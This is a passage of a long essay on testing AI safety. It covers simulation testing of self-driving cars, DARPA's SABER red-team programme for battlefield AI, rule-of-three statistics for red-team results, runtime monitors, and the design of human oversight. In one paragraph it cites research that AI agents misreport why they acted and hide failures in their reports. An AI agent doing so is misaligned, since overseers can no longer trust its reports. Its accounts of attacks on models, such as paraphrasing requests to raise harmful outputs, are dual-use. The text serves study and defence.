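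On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common. Feng's group could then estimate the crash rate to within 30% from about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a reduction of about 2,100 times. This reduction was smaller than the increase in crashes because the weights varied. A few heavily weighted crashes can dominate an estimate, so the testers need more crashes. The study varied other vehicles and road layouts but not the weather.

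### Recent tests of self-driving cars

Many of the same researchers have since used the method to design an examination that an independent tester would run. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines a test of basic skills, similar to a driving test, with an estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic. *Part II* (2026) applies both to Autoware, an open-source self-driving system.

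Autoware passed the tests for 6 of 14 skills. It never hit pedestrians at crosswalks, but it hit them in 79% of the tests where they crossed elsewhere. In simulated city traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 for an average human driver. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its crash rate can't be used to estimate theirs. The tests also showed that the car stopped unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, a fault that nobody had listed in advance and that the developers then fixed.

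The certificate for each skill depends on the assumption that a car that passes one test will probably pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues allow for this by testing risky situations more densely, but the assumption is still doubtful for neural networks, which can respond very differently to nearly identical images.

Other recent work has tried to make the simulated attacks more realistic. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) started from real crashes in China and tested Baidu's Apollo driving software on variations of them. The search covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, substantially more than random testing, but that figure does not account for dangers absent from the crash records. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (Guo, Xu and colleagues,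 2025) gave testers a setting for how aggressively the surrounding traffic behaves. A regulator would want to fix that setting in advance, because a provider could choose mild traffic to make its vehicle look safe, and a critic could choose traffic too aggressive for any driver to survive.

### What the simulator leaves out

The main objection to all these methods is that a search can only find failures the simulator can produce. If its makers never modelled low sun, even 100 million runs will contain no crash caused by it, and the estimate will look just as precise as if they had.

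*In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, reports that engineers who test self-driving cars find lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour costly or difficult to reproduce in simulation. A simulator may be good enough for testing steering decisions but not for testing cameras. The driving software can also behave differently after engineers compress it to fit the car's computer. In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) argue that a finite set of data can't cover an open world, so performance in use will be lower than test estimates.

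Field data offer some support for simulation. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers had adjusted how often simulated drivers make mistakes until the crash types resembled real ones. It also concerns how people drive, not what a camera detects. Field data can also add events to simulations that no engineer would have thought of. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes a simulator that retrieves real crashes resembling the current scene and uses them to guide the surrounding traffic.

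Track tests check some of the simulator's assumptions about the machine. Feng and colleagues drove a real car on two test tracks while software surrounded it with virtual traffic. They needed only 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other to estimate the crash rate to within 30%. These tests included real brakes, tyres and delays, but virtual cars are a poor test of whether the sensors would detect real ones. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared pure simulation, two mixtures of real and simulated testing, and fully real driving, and identified conditions in which failures did not carry over between them. The experiments used a small vehicle indoors, so they are better at showing where to look for discrepancies than at measuring them for a full-sized car.

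For cars, this reply seems fairly strong. Engineers can add each unexpected situation from the road to the simulator, and conditions such as low sun will be much the same the next time they occur.

### When the danger is an opponent

The reply is much weaker for weapons, because an enemy chooses which dangers arise. In the worked example, each crash counts as only 1/1,000 of a crash because the danger is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose the danger is instead a decoy that makes a weapon strike the wrong target in 1 of every 100 encounters where it is used. If the enemy learns that the decoy works and uses it in every encounter, wrongful strikes rise from 1 in a million encounters to 1 in 100.

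Adaptive stress testing has a similar weakness because it favors likely disturbances, and an enemy will choose effective ones even if they are unlikely. Falsification is less affected because it ignores likelihood. But testers must still decide what the enemy can do, such as how powerful its jammers are, which means guessing about secret equipment.

*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a defence research white paper, argues that tests under normal conditions provide no evidence of how a model behaves when an adversary is active. It says the civilian search tools transfer directly to defence, but lists jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps. Senator Kelly's bill would require a red team to assess these attacks, among others.

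Live exercises can find failures that simulators miss, because a human opponent may try something the simulator's makers didn't anticipate. SABER, a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is based on this idea. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced it as a 24-month effort to build an exemplary red team for battlefield AI. Most earlier attacks on AI had taken place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the model. DARPA's programme page, *SABER*, states that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

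DARPA's SABER programme plans two nine-month exercises, each with four experiments. One exercise uses a self-driving ground vehicle and the other a drone. The red team combines physical tricks such as camouflage and decoys with hacking, electronic warfare and attacks on the AI itself. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testing had focused too much on the model. An enemy could also interfere with the sensors, the data links or the terrain. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) adds that red teams will receive different amounts of information about the target, which could help distinguish what an enemy might do before capturing one from what it might do afterwards.

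The long-term aim is partly automated. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, a presentation to potential contractors, describes a software agent that would study a weapon's components and recommend which attacks to use. The presentation also gives a formula for the red team's effectiveness:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (weighted average of *P*, *T* and *C*)

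For the ground vehicle, *P* is its average speed under attack divided by its normal speed, while *T* and *C* are the time and cost of preparing the attack, each put on a common scale. If an attack slows the vehicle from 20 mph to 8 mph, *P* is 0.4. If *T* and *C* are both 0.5 and all three count equally, effectiveness is about 2.1. The score would rise to 2.5 if the attack slowed the vehicle to 4 mph, or if the original attack were prepared faster, with *T* at 0.3. The programme aims to raise its score by 20% by the third experiment of each exercise and 40% by the fourth.

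The change in a vehicle's average speed is a reasonable measure of a red team's progress but a poor measure of danger to people. If an attack hid a soldier from the vehicle's cameras and the vehicle drove into him at full speed, its average speed might hardly change. A safety regulator would have to count such collisions separately.

DARPA has published SABER's design, but by early December 2026 it appeared to have published no results. The presentation marks parts of the programme as classified, so some results may never become public. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests, which suggests the work will run into 2028. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reported in January that RACER, the off-road driving software used in the vehicle SABER plans to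 attack, was ready for transfer to military units.

Even a thorough exercise covers only the attacks one red team could devise in the time it had. An enemy may have months to study a captured drone and can change its methods after each failure. If SABER's red team found that a painted panel stopped the vehicle, engineers might fix the fault within weeks, but they would need another exercise to learn whether a different panel would stop the repaired version.

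## What test results prove about the risk of death

Suppose a red team sends the triage system 100 letters about dying patients, each written to fool it, and the system ranks 30 of the patients as routine. The attack success rate is 30%, but the hospital may miss a different share of its dying patients, because real letters aren't usually written to fool the system.

### From attacks to deaths

The result does prove that the system has a fault, and a single success would have been enough for that. To estimate deaths, the hospital also needs to know how often such letters arrive, how often the system fails without them, and how many failures the nurse catches. In the invented hospital, a missed patient dies unless the nurse steps in, so:

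deaths a year = (attacked patients × attack success rate + other patients × ordinary miss rate) × (1 − catch rate)

Both groups include only critical patients, those with the deadly condition. If one hostile letter a year concerns such a patient, attacks cause 0.3 misses a year and ordinary errors cause about 50. Fixing every fault the red team found would prevent about one miss every three years. If a criminal gang altered 500 letters about critical patients, the same 30% miss rate would cause 150 misses. Testing the software cannot show how many attacks will occur, because that depends on who wants to attack and what they would gain.

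Attack success rates are often hard to compare. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a rate is meaningful only under a stated threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals and resources and what counts as success. They examine a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The 89% came from picking the most harmful-looking of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% came from a single response to each, so we can't tell from these rates which method works better.

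### The rule of three

To estimate the ordinary miss rate, testers need cases that resemble the patients who actually arrive. Suppose the system misses a share *p* of critical patients. The chance that it ranks *n* of them correctly in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After *n* trials without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. This means that if the true rate were above 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would happen less than one time in 20. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

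According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance on drug safety already uses this rule to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no trial participant had. If 3,000 people took a drug and none had a stroke, the drug could still cause a stroke in one of every 1,000 patients.

To show that the triage system misses fewer than 0.1% of critical patients, testers must run it on 2,995 of them without a miss. Only one arrival in 100 is critical, so the test would need about 300,000 patients, or three years of the hospital's intake. The present system misses one critical patient in 20. About 20 arrive each week, so it would miss about one a week and fail the test long before then.

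A provider could make the test far easier by counting all arrivals. The hospital sees 2,995 patients in 11 days, and a run with no misses would show that the system wrongly dismisses fewer than one arrival in 1,000. This standard sounds the same but would allow 100 misses a year, twice as many as now. The present system would have a 22% chance of passing.

Many red-team tests are too small to support a limit of one in 1,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful answers to the 313 prompts in StrongREJECT, a public benchmark. If a model gives no harmful answers on the largest set the paper reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, the result supports a limit of only one in 701.

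A system can miss a patient and still pass, but the test then needs more patients. Showing the same 0.1% limit takes about 4,700 critical patients if the system misses one, and 6,300 if it misses two. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI control software, adds that the number grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The tester also has to fix the number of patients in advance, because a provider that keeps adding patients until the result looks good will sometimes pass a bad system by luck. Statistical methods that allow for repeated checking avoid this problem but need a somewhat larger sample.

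### What the rule assumes

The derivation multiplies (1 − *p*) by itself *n* times, which is correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose a tester takes 300 patients and has a language model reword each record ten times. If wording makes no difference, the resulting 3,000 cases provide only as much evidence as the original 300, and the limit is 1% instead of 0.1%.

Wording can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model paraphrase harmful requests without trying to make them more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19%. A system that handles one wording safely may fail on another, so the test needs new patients,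 each described in the patient's own words.

The test cases must also represent actual use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) stresses that testers must sample at random from the real pattern of use, which is different from using the system "randomly". Even stored hospital records can be unrepresentative, for instance if they leave out patients who left before anyone examined them.

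Language models can also give different answers to the same input. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When the researchers turned on the usual randomness and collected 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. The rule of three still applies if the tester runs each new patient once with the hospital's own settings, because every trial then includes this randomness. The result is unreliable if the tester turns the randomness off and the hospital leaves it on.

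Test results also depend on whether someone notices the failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a study reports no harm from a treatment, readers should ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. A hospital that never learns what happened to the patients it sent home will record very few misses. A judge model that overlooks dangerous rankings likewise reduces the number of failures recorded.

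### What an update does to the evidence

The failure rate also has to stay the same during and after the test. If the provider changes the model, the old results are evidence about the new version only to the extent that the two versions behave alike.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that an attempted fix may introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault could do. In their view, the only way to regain confidence in the repaired program was to run it for a long time without a failure.

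Suppose the provider updates the triage system every three months. About 250 critical patients arrive between updates, so even a perfect record shows only that the miss rate is below 1.2%. The hospital could go ten years without a miss and still never have enough data on the version in use to show that its miss rate is below 0.1%. A legal duty to retest after significant changes helps only if the retest includes enough cases.

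Replaying stored cases is much quicker. If the new version also ranks the same 2,995 critical patients correctly, the 0.1% limit applies to it too, provided that nobody used those patients to train or select it. That condition is hard to maintain over many updates, because a provider that discards every version that misranks any of the 2,995 will eventually sell one that passed partly by chance. The test results can also stop being valid while the software stays the same, for example if a new virus changes what a dying patient looks like.

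### Failures too rare to test for

In 2013, about 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, they would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that they were safer at all, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

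At the same speed, a larger fleet of 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months. But the cars would have to drive those miles on public roads with unchanged software, and the evidence would arrive after the decision it was supposed to inform. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

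Airliners have to meet a much stricter standard. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the working life of all the aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They showed that if someone starts with no other knowledge of a system and sees it run for *t* hours without failing, they should give even odds that it will run for another *t* hours. They would therefore need to see a billion hours of testing without a failure to give even odds on a billion more.

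Repairing each fault as it appears does not solve the problem, because testing finds the common faults first and the rare ones take much longer to find. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, examines a program whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, and finding the last bug would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

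Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. At ten inputs a second, their example needs more than a million years of testing. At one input a day, with each test taking a tenth of a second, it needs 1.3 years. The triage system comes close to this exception because it receives only 274 patients a day, and a computer might rank 300,000 stored patients overnight. Finding 2,995 critical patients with known outcomes would take longer, but thirty similar hospitals would together see that many in about five weeks. A drone's flight computer fits the exception much less well because it handles sensor data many times a second.

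Developers of language models have also tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimated how likely each query was to produce a harmful answer, even if the answer it produced in the test was harmless. The highest of these probabilities rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, so the researchers could fit a line to the top ten and extend it. When they used 900 queries to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough to show developers where to look, but a regulator would want to know whether to expect one death or ten. The method also assumes that real users send the same mix of queries as the testers.

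### Evidence from outside the test

Regulators certify airliners anyway, and the safety record suggests that they are right to. They can because engineers know a great deal about how the aircraft's software works. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers set out that knowledge in an assurance case, a structured argument that breaks a main claim, such as "this system will fail no more than once in a million uses", into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The evidence might include an analysis of possible hazards, a check of the code against its specification, and test results.

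Such an argument makes each hour of testing stronger evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that if it leaves engineers 95% confident that the system has no dangerous faults, *n* hours without a failure make another 10*n* likely. Testing for 10,000 hours without a failure could then justify the first 100,000 hours of service, and that experience could justify the next stage.

The weak point is the 5% doubt. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, supposes that 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, while 10% turn out much worse, at one in 100. The risk of flying on a new model is then:

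0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. Engineers can reduce it with a second, more modest argument. If they could show that even the bad models would have no more than one accident in 10,000 flights, the overall risk would fall to about one in 100,000. Long operation without surprises reduces it further.

Even 95% confidence in a neural network's design is hard to justify, because the network's behaviour comes from training and engineers cannot read it from the code. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible at present to understand a network well enough to justify that confidence.

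A developer's record is another kind of prior evidence. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone who starts with no opinion about the developer. If all *n* of the developer's past products met the standard, the chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, the eleventh product has an 11-in-12 chance, which leaves a lot of doubt about a system that can kill. The formula assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good way to measure how similar two AI models are.

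Bloomfield and Rushby would rather trust runtime monitors, which are simpler programs that check the AI's output during use and override it if it looks dangerous. In the hospital, a monitor could mark as urgent any patient whose blood pressure was below a set limit, whatever the AI decided. If it caught 90% of the 50 misses, only five would remain. But the monitor, like the nurse, may do much worse on the patients the AI misses than on critical patients in general. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same problem in software, where separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A monitor in a car would also have to detect a pedestrian before it could check whether the car was about to hit them, and that usually takes more AI.

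Independent safeguards are still worth having. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, designers could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it was. Designers who needed a lower risk had to add separate protection.

A staged release gathers evidence in use while limiting the damage if the system is worse than expected. The hospital could begin by having the AI rank patients without showing anyone the results, then use it at one site, and later at ten. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies for cars, along with rules designed to change as results came in. The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects that early users bear more of the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but think staged release is ethical if the risk is tolerable at every stage. It also depends on people reporting and investigating failures,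 as airlines do, and on updates not repeatedly forcing the count of uses to start over.

Formal proof can cover every possible input, which no test can do, but only if engineers can specify exactly what the software should do. They can for the blood-pressure monitor, so they could prove that it never lets a reading below the limit through as routine, but not that the limit was medically right or that the nurse had typed the reading correctly. Littlewood and Strigini note more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

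Proof can also reduce the testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) describes a method that samples only the inputs that analysis has left unresolved. Suppose a proved monitor handles 90% of critical patients. The AI then needs a miss rate below 1% on the remaining 10% to keep the overall rate below 0.1%, and showing this takes 299 patients instead of 2,995. A single hospital that sees 100 such patients a year would still need three years to test that many, so the method saves time only for testers who can select these patients from a large archive.

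### Writing a pass mark

Since the AI Act leaves the choice of thresholds to providers, a regulator or hospital that wants a particular level of safety has to write it down. Nobody could test this version:

> The system must undergo rigorous red-teaming and must not pose an unacceptable risk of death to patients.

If a requirement has no number, a provider could claim that almost any result met it. Adding a number is not always enough. "No more than one death per billion hours" is precise, but no provider could demonstrate it before release. "An attack success rate below 1%" is easy to meet if the provider chooses the attacks. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) argues that a count can't be interpreted without a sampling rule, a target behaviour and an error criterion. It cites a report on Google's Gemini in which a challenge counted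 as solved after one success in 5 to 30 attempts.

A tester could carry out this version:

> An independent tester must randomly choose 6,300 patients from all who came to the participating hospitals in the past two years and turned out to have the deadly condition. The provider must not have seen their records. The version on sale must rank each patient once, using the hospitals' settings and only the information available on arrival. It passes if it marks no more than two patients as routine. The result expires if the provider changes the model, its instructions or its settings.

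A system that misses 0.1% or more of critical patients would have at most a 5% chance of passing. Allowing two misses makes a good system less likely to fail by chance. A system with a true miss rate of 0.02% would fail this test 13% of the time, compared with 45% of the time on a test that allowed no misses in 2,995 patients. The invented hospital sees only 2,000 critical patients in two years, so at least four hospitals of its size would have to pool their records.

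The regulator could set a separate limit on successful attacks, such as ten in 1,000 letters that an independent tester writes without seeing the system's replies. A system that passed both tests could still miss more than 0.1% of critical patients if someone began sending many hostile letters.

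## Designing the human's role and testing whether it works

The number of patients who die from the triage system's errors depends partly on the nurse who reviews its rankings, however well the provider tests the system. A hospital can design her job to give her a fair chance of catching errors, and it can measure how many she catches. Article 14 of the AI Act covers the design of her job but not the measurement.

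### How good the reviewer has to be

A nurse who can overrule a wrong ranking can also overrule a right one. In the invented hospital, the system correctly flags 950 of the year's 1,000 critical patients and misses 50. Suppose the nurse reviews every ranking and wrongly downgrades 2% of the 950, or 19 people. If she catches a share *c* of the misses, then:

patients missed after review = 50 × (1 − *c*) + 19

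| Catch rate | Misses she doesn't catch | Patients she wrongly downgrades | Total missed | Compared with no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 21 fewer |
| 40% | 30 | 19 | 49 | 1 fewer |
| 38% | 31 | 19 | 50 | No change |
| 20% | 40 | 19 | 59 | 9 more |

Below 38%, the review does more harm than good, because the nurse rescues fewer patients than she downgrades by mistake. This harm is harder to avoid when the software is more accurate. If an update cut the system's misses to 10, the nurse could rescue at most 10 patients. She would still downgrade about 20 by mistake if her error rate on correctly flagged patients stayed at 2%.

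The hospital can avoid much of this harm by letting the nurse move a patient up the queue on her own but requiring a doctor's agreement to move anyone down. Wrongful downgrades should then become rare, and almost any catch rate would help. However, the urgent queue would be longer, and a patient she moved up unnecessarily may delay treatment for someone who is dying.

Reviewing all 274 daily arrivals at two minutes each takes about nine hours a day. That is manageable on average, since 11 or 12 patients an hour need less than 25 minutes of her time. But if 40 people arrive in one hour, she would need 80 minutes. She must then let patients wait or spend less time on each, and the hospital should decide in advance which she should do.

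### What an overseer needs

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements for overseers from earlier research: they must know enough about the system, be able to change what it does, be in control of their own actions, and want to do the job properly. Fatigue and threats from a boss both undermine overseers' control of their own actions. For a hospital or an army, the four requirements amount to six things that it can provide and an auditor can check.

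| What the overseer needs | How to provide it | Signs in the records that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Staff for the busiest hour; set a safe default for cases still waiting | Approvals a few seconds apart; faster approvals when more cases arrive |
| Independent information | Show original data; have the overseer judge before seeing the AI's answer | Overseers approve without opening the original data; their notes copy the AI's wording |
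| Skill | Regular work without the AI; tests on hard cases | Scores on unaided work fall over time |
| Authority to refuse | Overrides take effect at once | Managers routinely reverse overrides; people write down doubts but approve anyway |
| A working way to stop the system | A control within reach, regular drills, a rehearsed fallback | No drills on file, or drills that take longer than the harm would |
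| No penalty for using it | Leave overrides out of performance targets; protect people who report problems | Overrides drop after a reprimand; only senior staff ever override |

Lawmakers tend to start with time because they can specify it as a number. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) proposes a legal minimum of five seconds for a person to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the minimum, and defensive systems that must react immediately would be exempt. The same group's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* accepts that interface design, training and experience also matter, but argues that they are useless without time to think. That seems right, but in five seconds a person could only notice that the screen labels a building as a school, not find out whether a "barracks" label was ten years old.

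Independent information may matter more. If the nurse sees only the system's summary of a referral letter, and the summary leaves out a blood pressure of 70, she can read the summary for an hour without finding the error. She needs the letter, the monitor reading, and preferably the patient. The order also matters, because people who see an AI's answer first tend to agree with it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found that making people engage before accepting advice, for example by deciding for themselves first, reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. Participants liked these designs less, which helps explain why few products include them.

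AI agents make independent information harder to get. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents can misreport why they acted and write reports that conceal failures. They also cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. An overseer therefore needs records that the agent did not write, such as the operating system's log of which files changed.

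A stop control is useful only if staff can do the work without the system. Stopping the triage system means sorting 274 patients a day by hand, so the hospital needs enough nurses who still know how. An unintended penalty can discourage nurses from overriding the system just as much as a staff shortage can. If a manager questions a nurse about 30 patients she moved up who turned out to be fine, she will probably move fewer up next month and miss some who are dying.

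The nurse can also miss errors that show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone studies many outputs together and can have the system retrained or redesigned. The nurse might see nothing odd when the system marks one woman with indigestion as routine, but a safety officer with six months of records might notice that it keeps ranking such women too low.

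### How readily people defer

For *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 people, one at a time, to a meeting room. For half of them, it took a confused route with detours. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, though they could have left the way they came in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the door they had used before. The study probably overstates how readily people would follow a robot in a real fire, since volunteers in a university building may trust that nobody will let them get hurt. But it suggests that seeing a machine fail once is not enough to make people doubt it.

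Professionals also defer to AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The very experienced radiologists scored 82% and 46%, though there were only five of them.

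If the triage nurse caught errors at the experts' rate of 46%, the hospital would miss 46 patients instead of 50. At the beginners' rate of 20%, it would miss 59. The comparison is loose because classifying a mammogram is a different job, and 30% of those 40 suggestions were wrong, compared with one in 2,000 triage rankings. The nurse would probably be less alert because errors in triage are rarer.

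Training does not reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Doctors whose chatbot advice contained planted errors in half of their cases scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice contained no planted errors.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task closer to air defence. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after hearing advice from a human analyst or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the pattern may be different for soldiers.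 If it holds for them, a one-day introduction to a new targeting system could make operators trust it more without making them better at judging it.

### Losing the skill to check

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In these unaided examinations, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. The data covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

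The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so the decline could have other causes, such as a heavier workload or healthier patients. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a statistical range of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The result is still worrying because these doctors had years of practice and the decline appeared within months.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a 2026 paper by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, reports a related effect in people learning something new. In a randomised experiment, 52 software developers completed tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill someone supervising a coding agent needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things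 did better than those who let it write everything.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying work. They also warn that if people carelessly approve bad actions, later models may learn that those actions are acceptable, because developers commonly train models on human feedback.

### When people and AI do better together

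Human review does not always fail. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. Results published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 covered cancers that emerged between screenings, many of which screening had missed. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, which showed that the AI group did no worse.

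Radiologists in both Dratsch's study and MASAI saw an AI's opinion of mammograms. In Dratsch's study the AI's suggestions were wrong for 12 of 40 scans, whereas MASAI used a real product that was usually right. The two results are compatible because an AI can improve care overall while making people worse at catching its mistakes. A regulator who looks only at the overall result will not learn how often people catch those mistakes.

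Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. A hospital should therefore find out whether its nurses rank patients better than the software does before deciding what the nurses should review.

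Usage data on agents are also more encouraging than the research on approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of the company's coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble instead, which could be a better use of their attention. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

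### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can engage incoming missiles almost automatically while its crew supervises. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base, killing both crew members. After an inquiry, Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in 2004 that Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path fitted very broad criteria. The Tornado's friend-or-foe equipment did not identify it, probably because of a fault. The battery lacked its full communications equipment, so its crew did not have the wider picture of air traffic that other units could have provided.

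The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course. Under the proposed five-second rule, they would have had ample time, but they lacked independent information and practice at questioning the system.

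On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. US Central Command's investigation found that the Patriot system had misidentified the jet as an enemy missile.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and found that the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its assigned areas, so its operators had good reason to trust it. But designers had built it to run largely by itself under heavy missile attack, and instructors had trained operators to trust the software. Patriot faced those nine missiles in Iraq, where coalition aircraft also made about 41,000 flights. Even if the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, about four of every 13 apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft.

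The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to support this. Adding only an approval step would not have fixed the misleading display.

### Iran: what is known about review times

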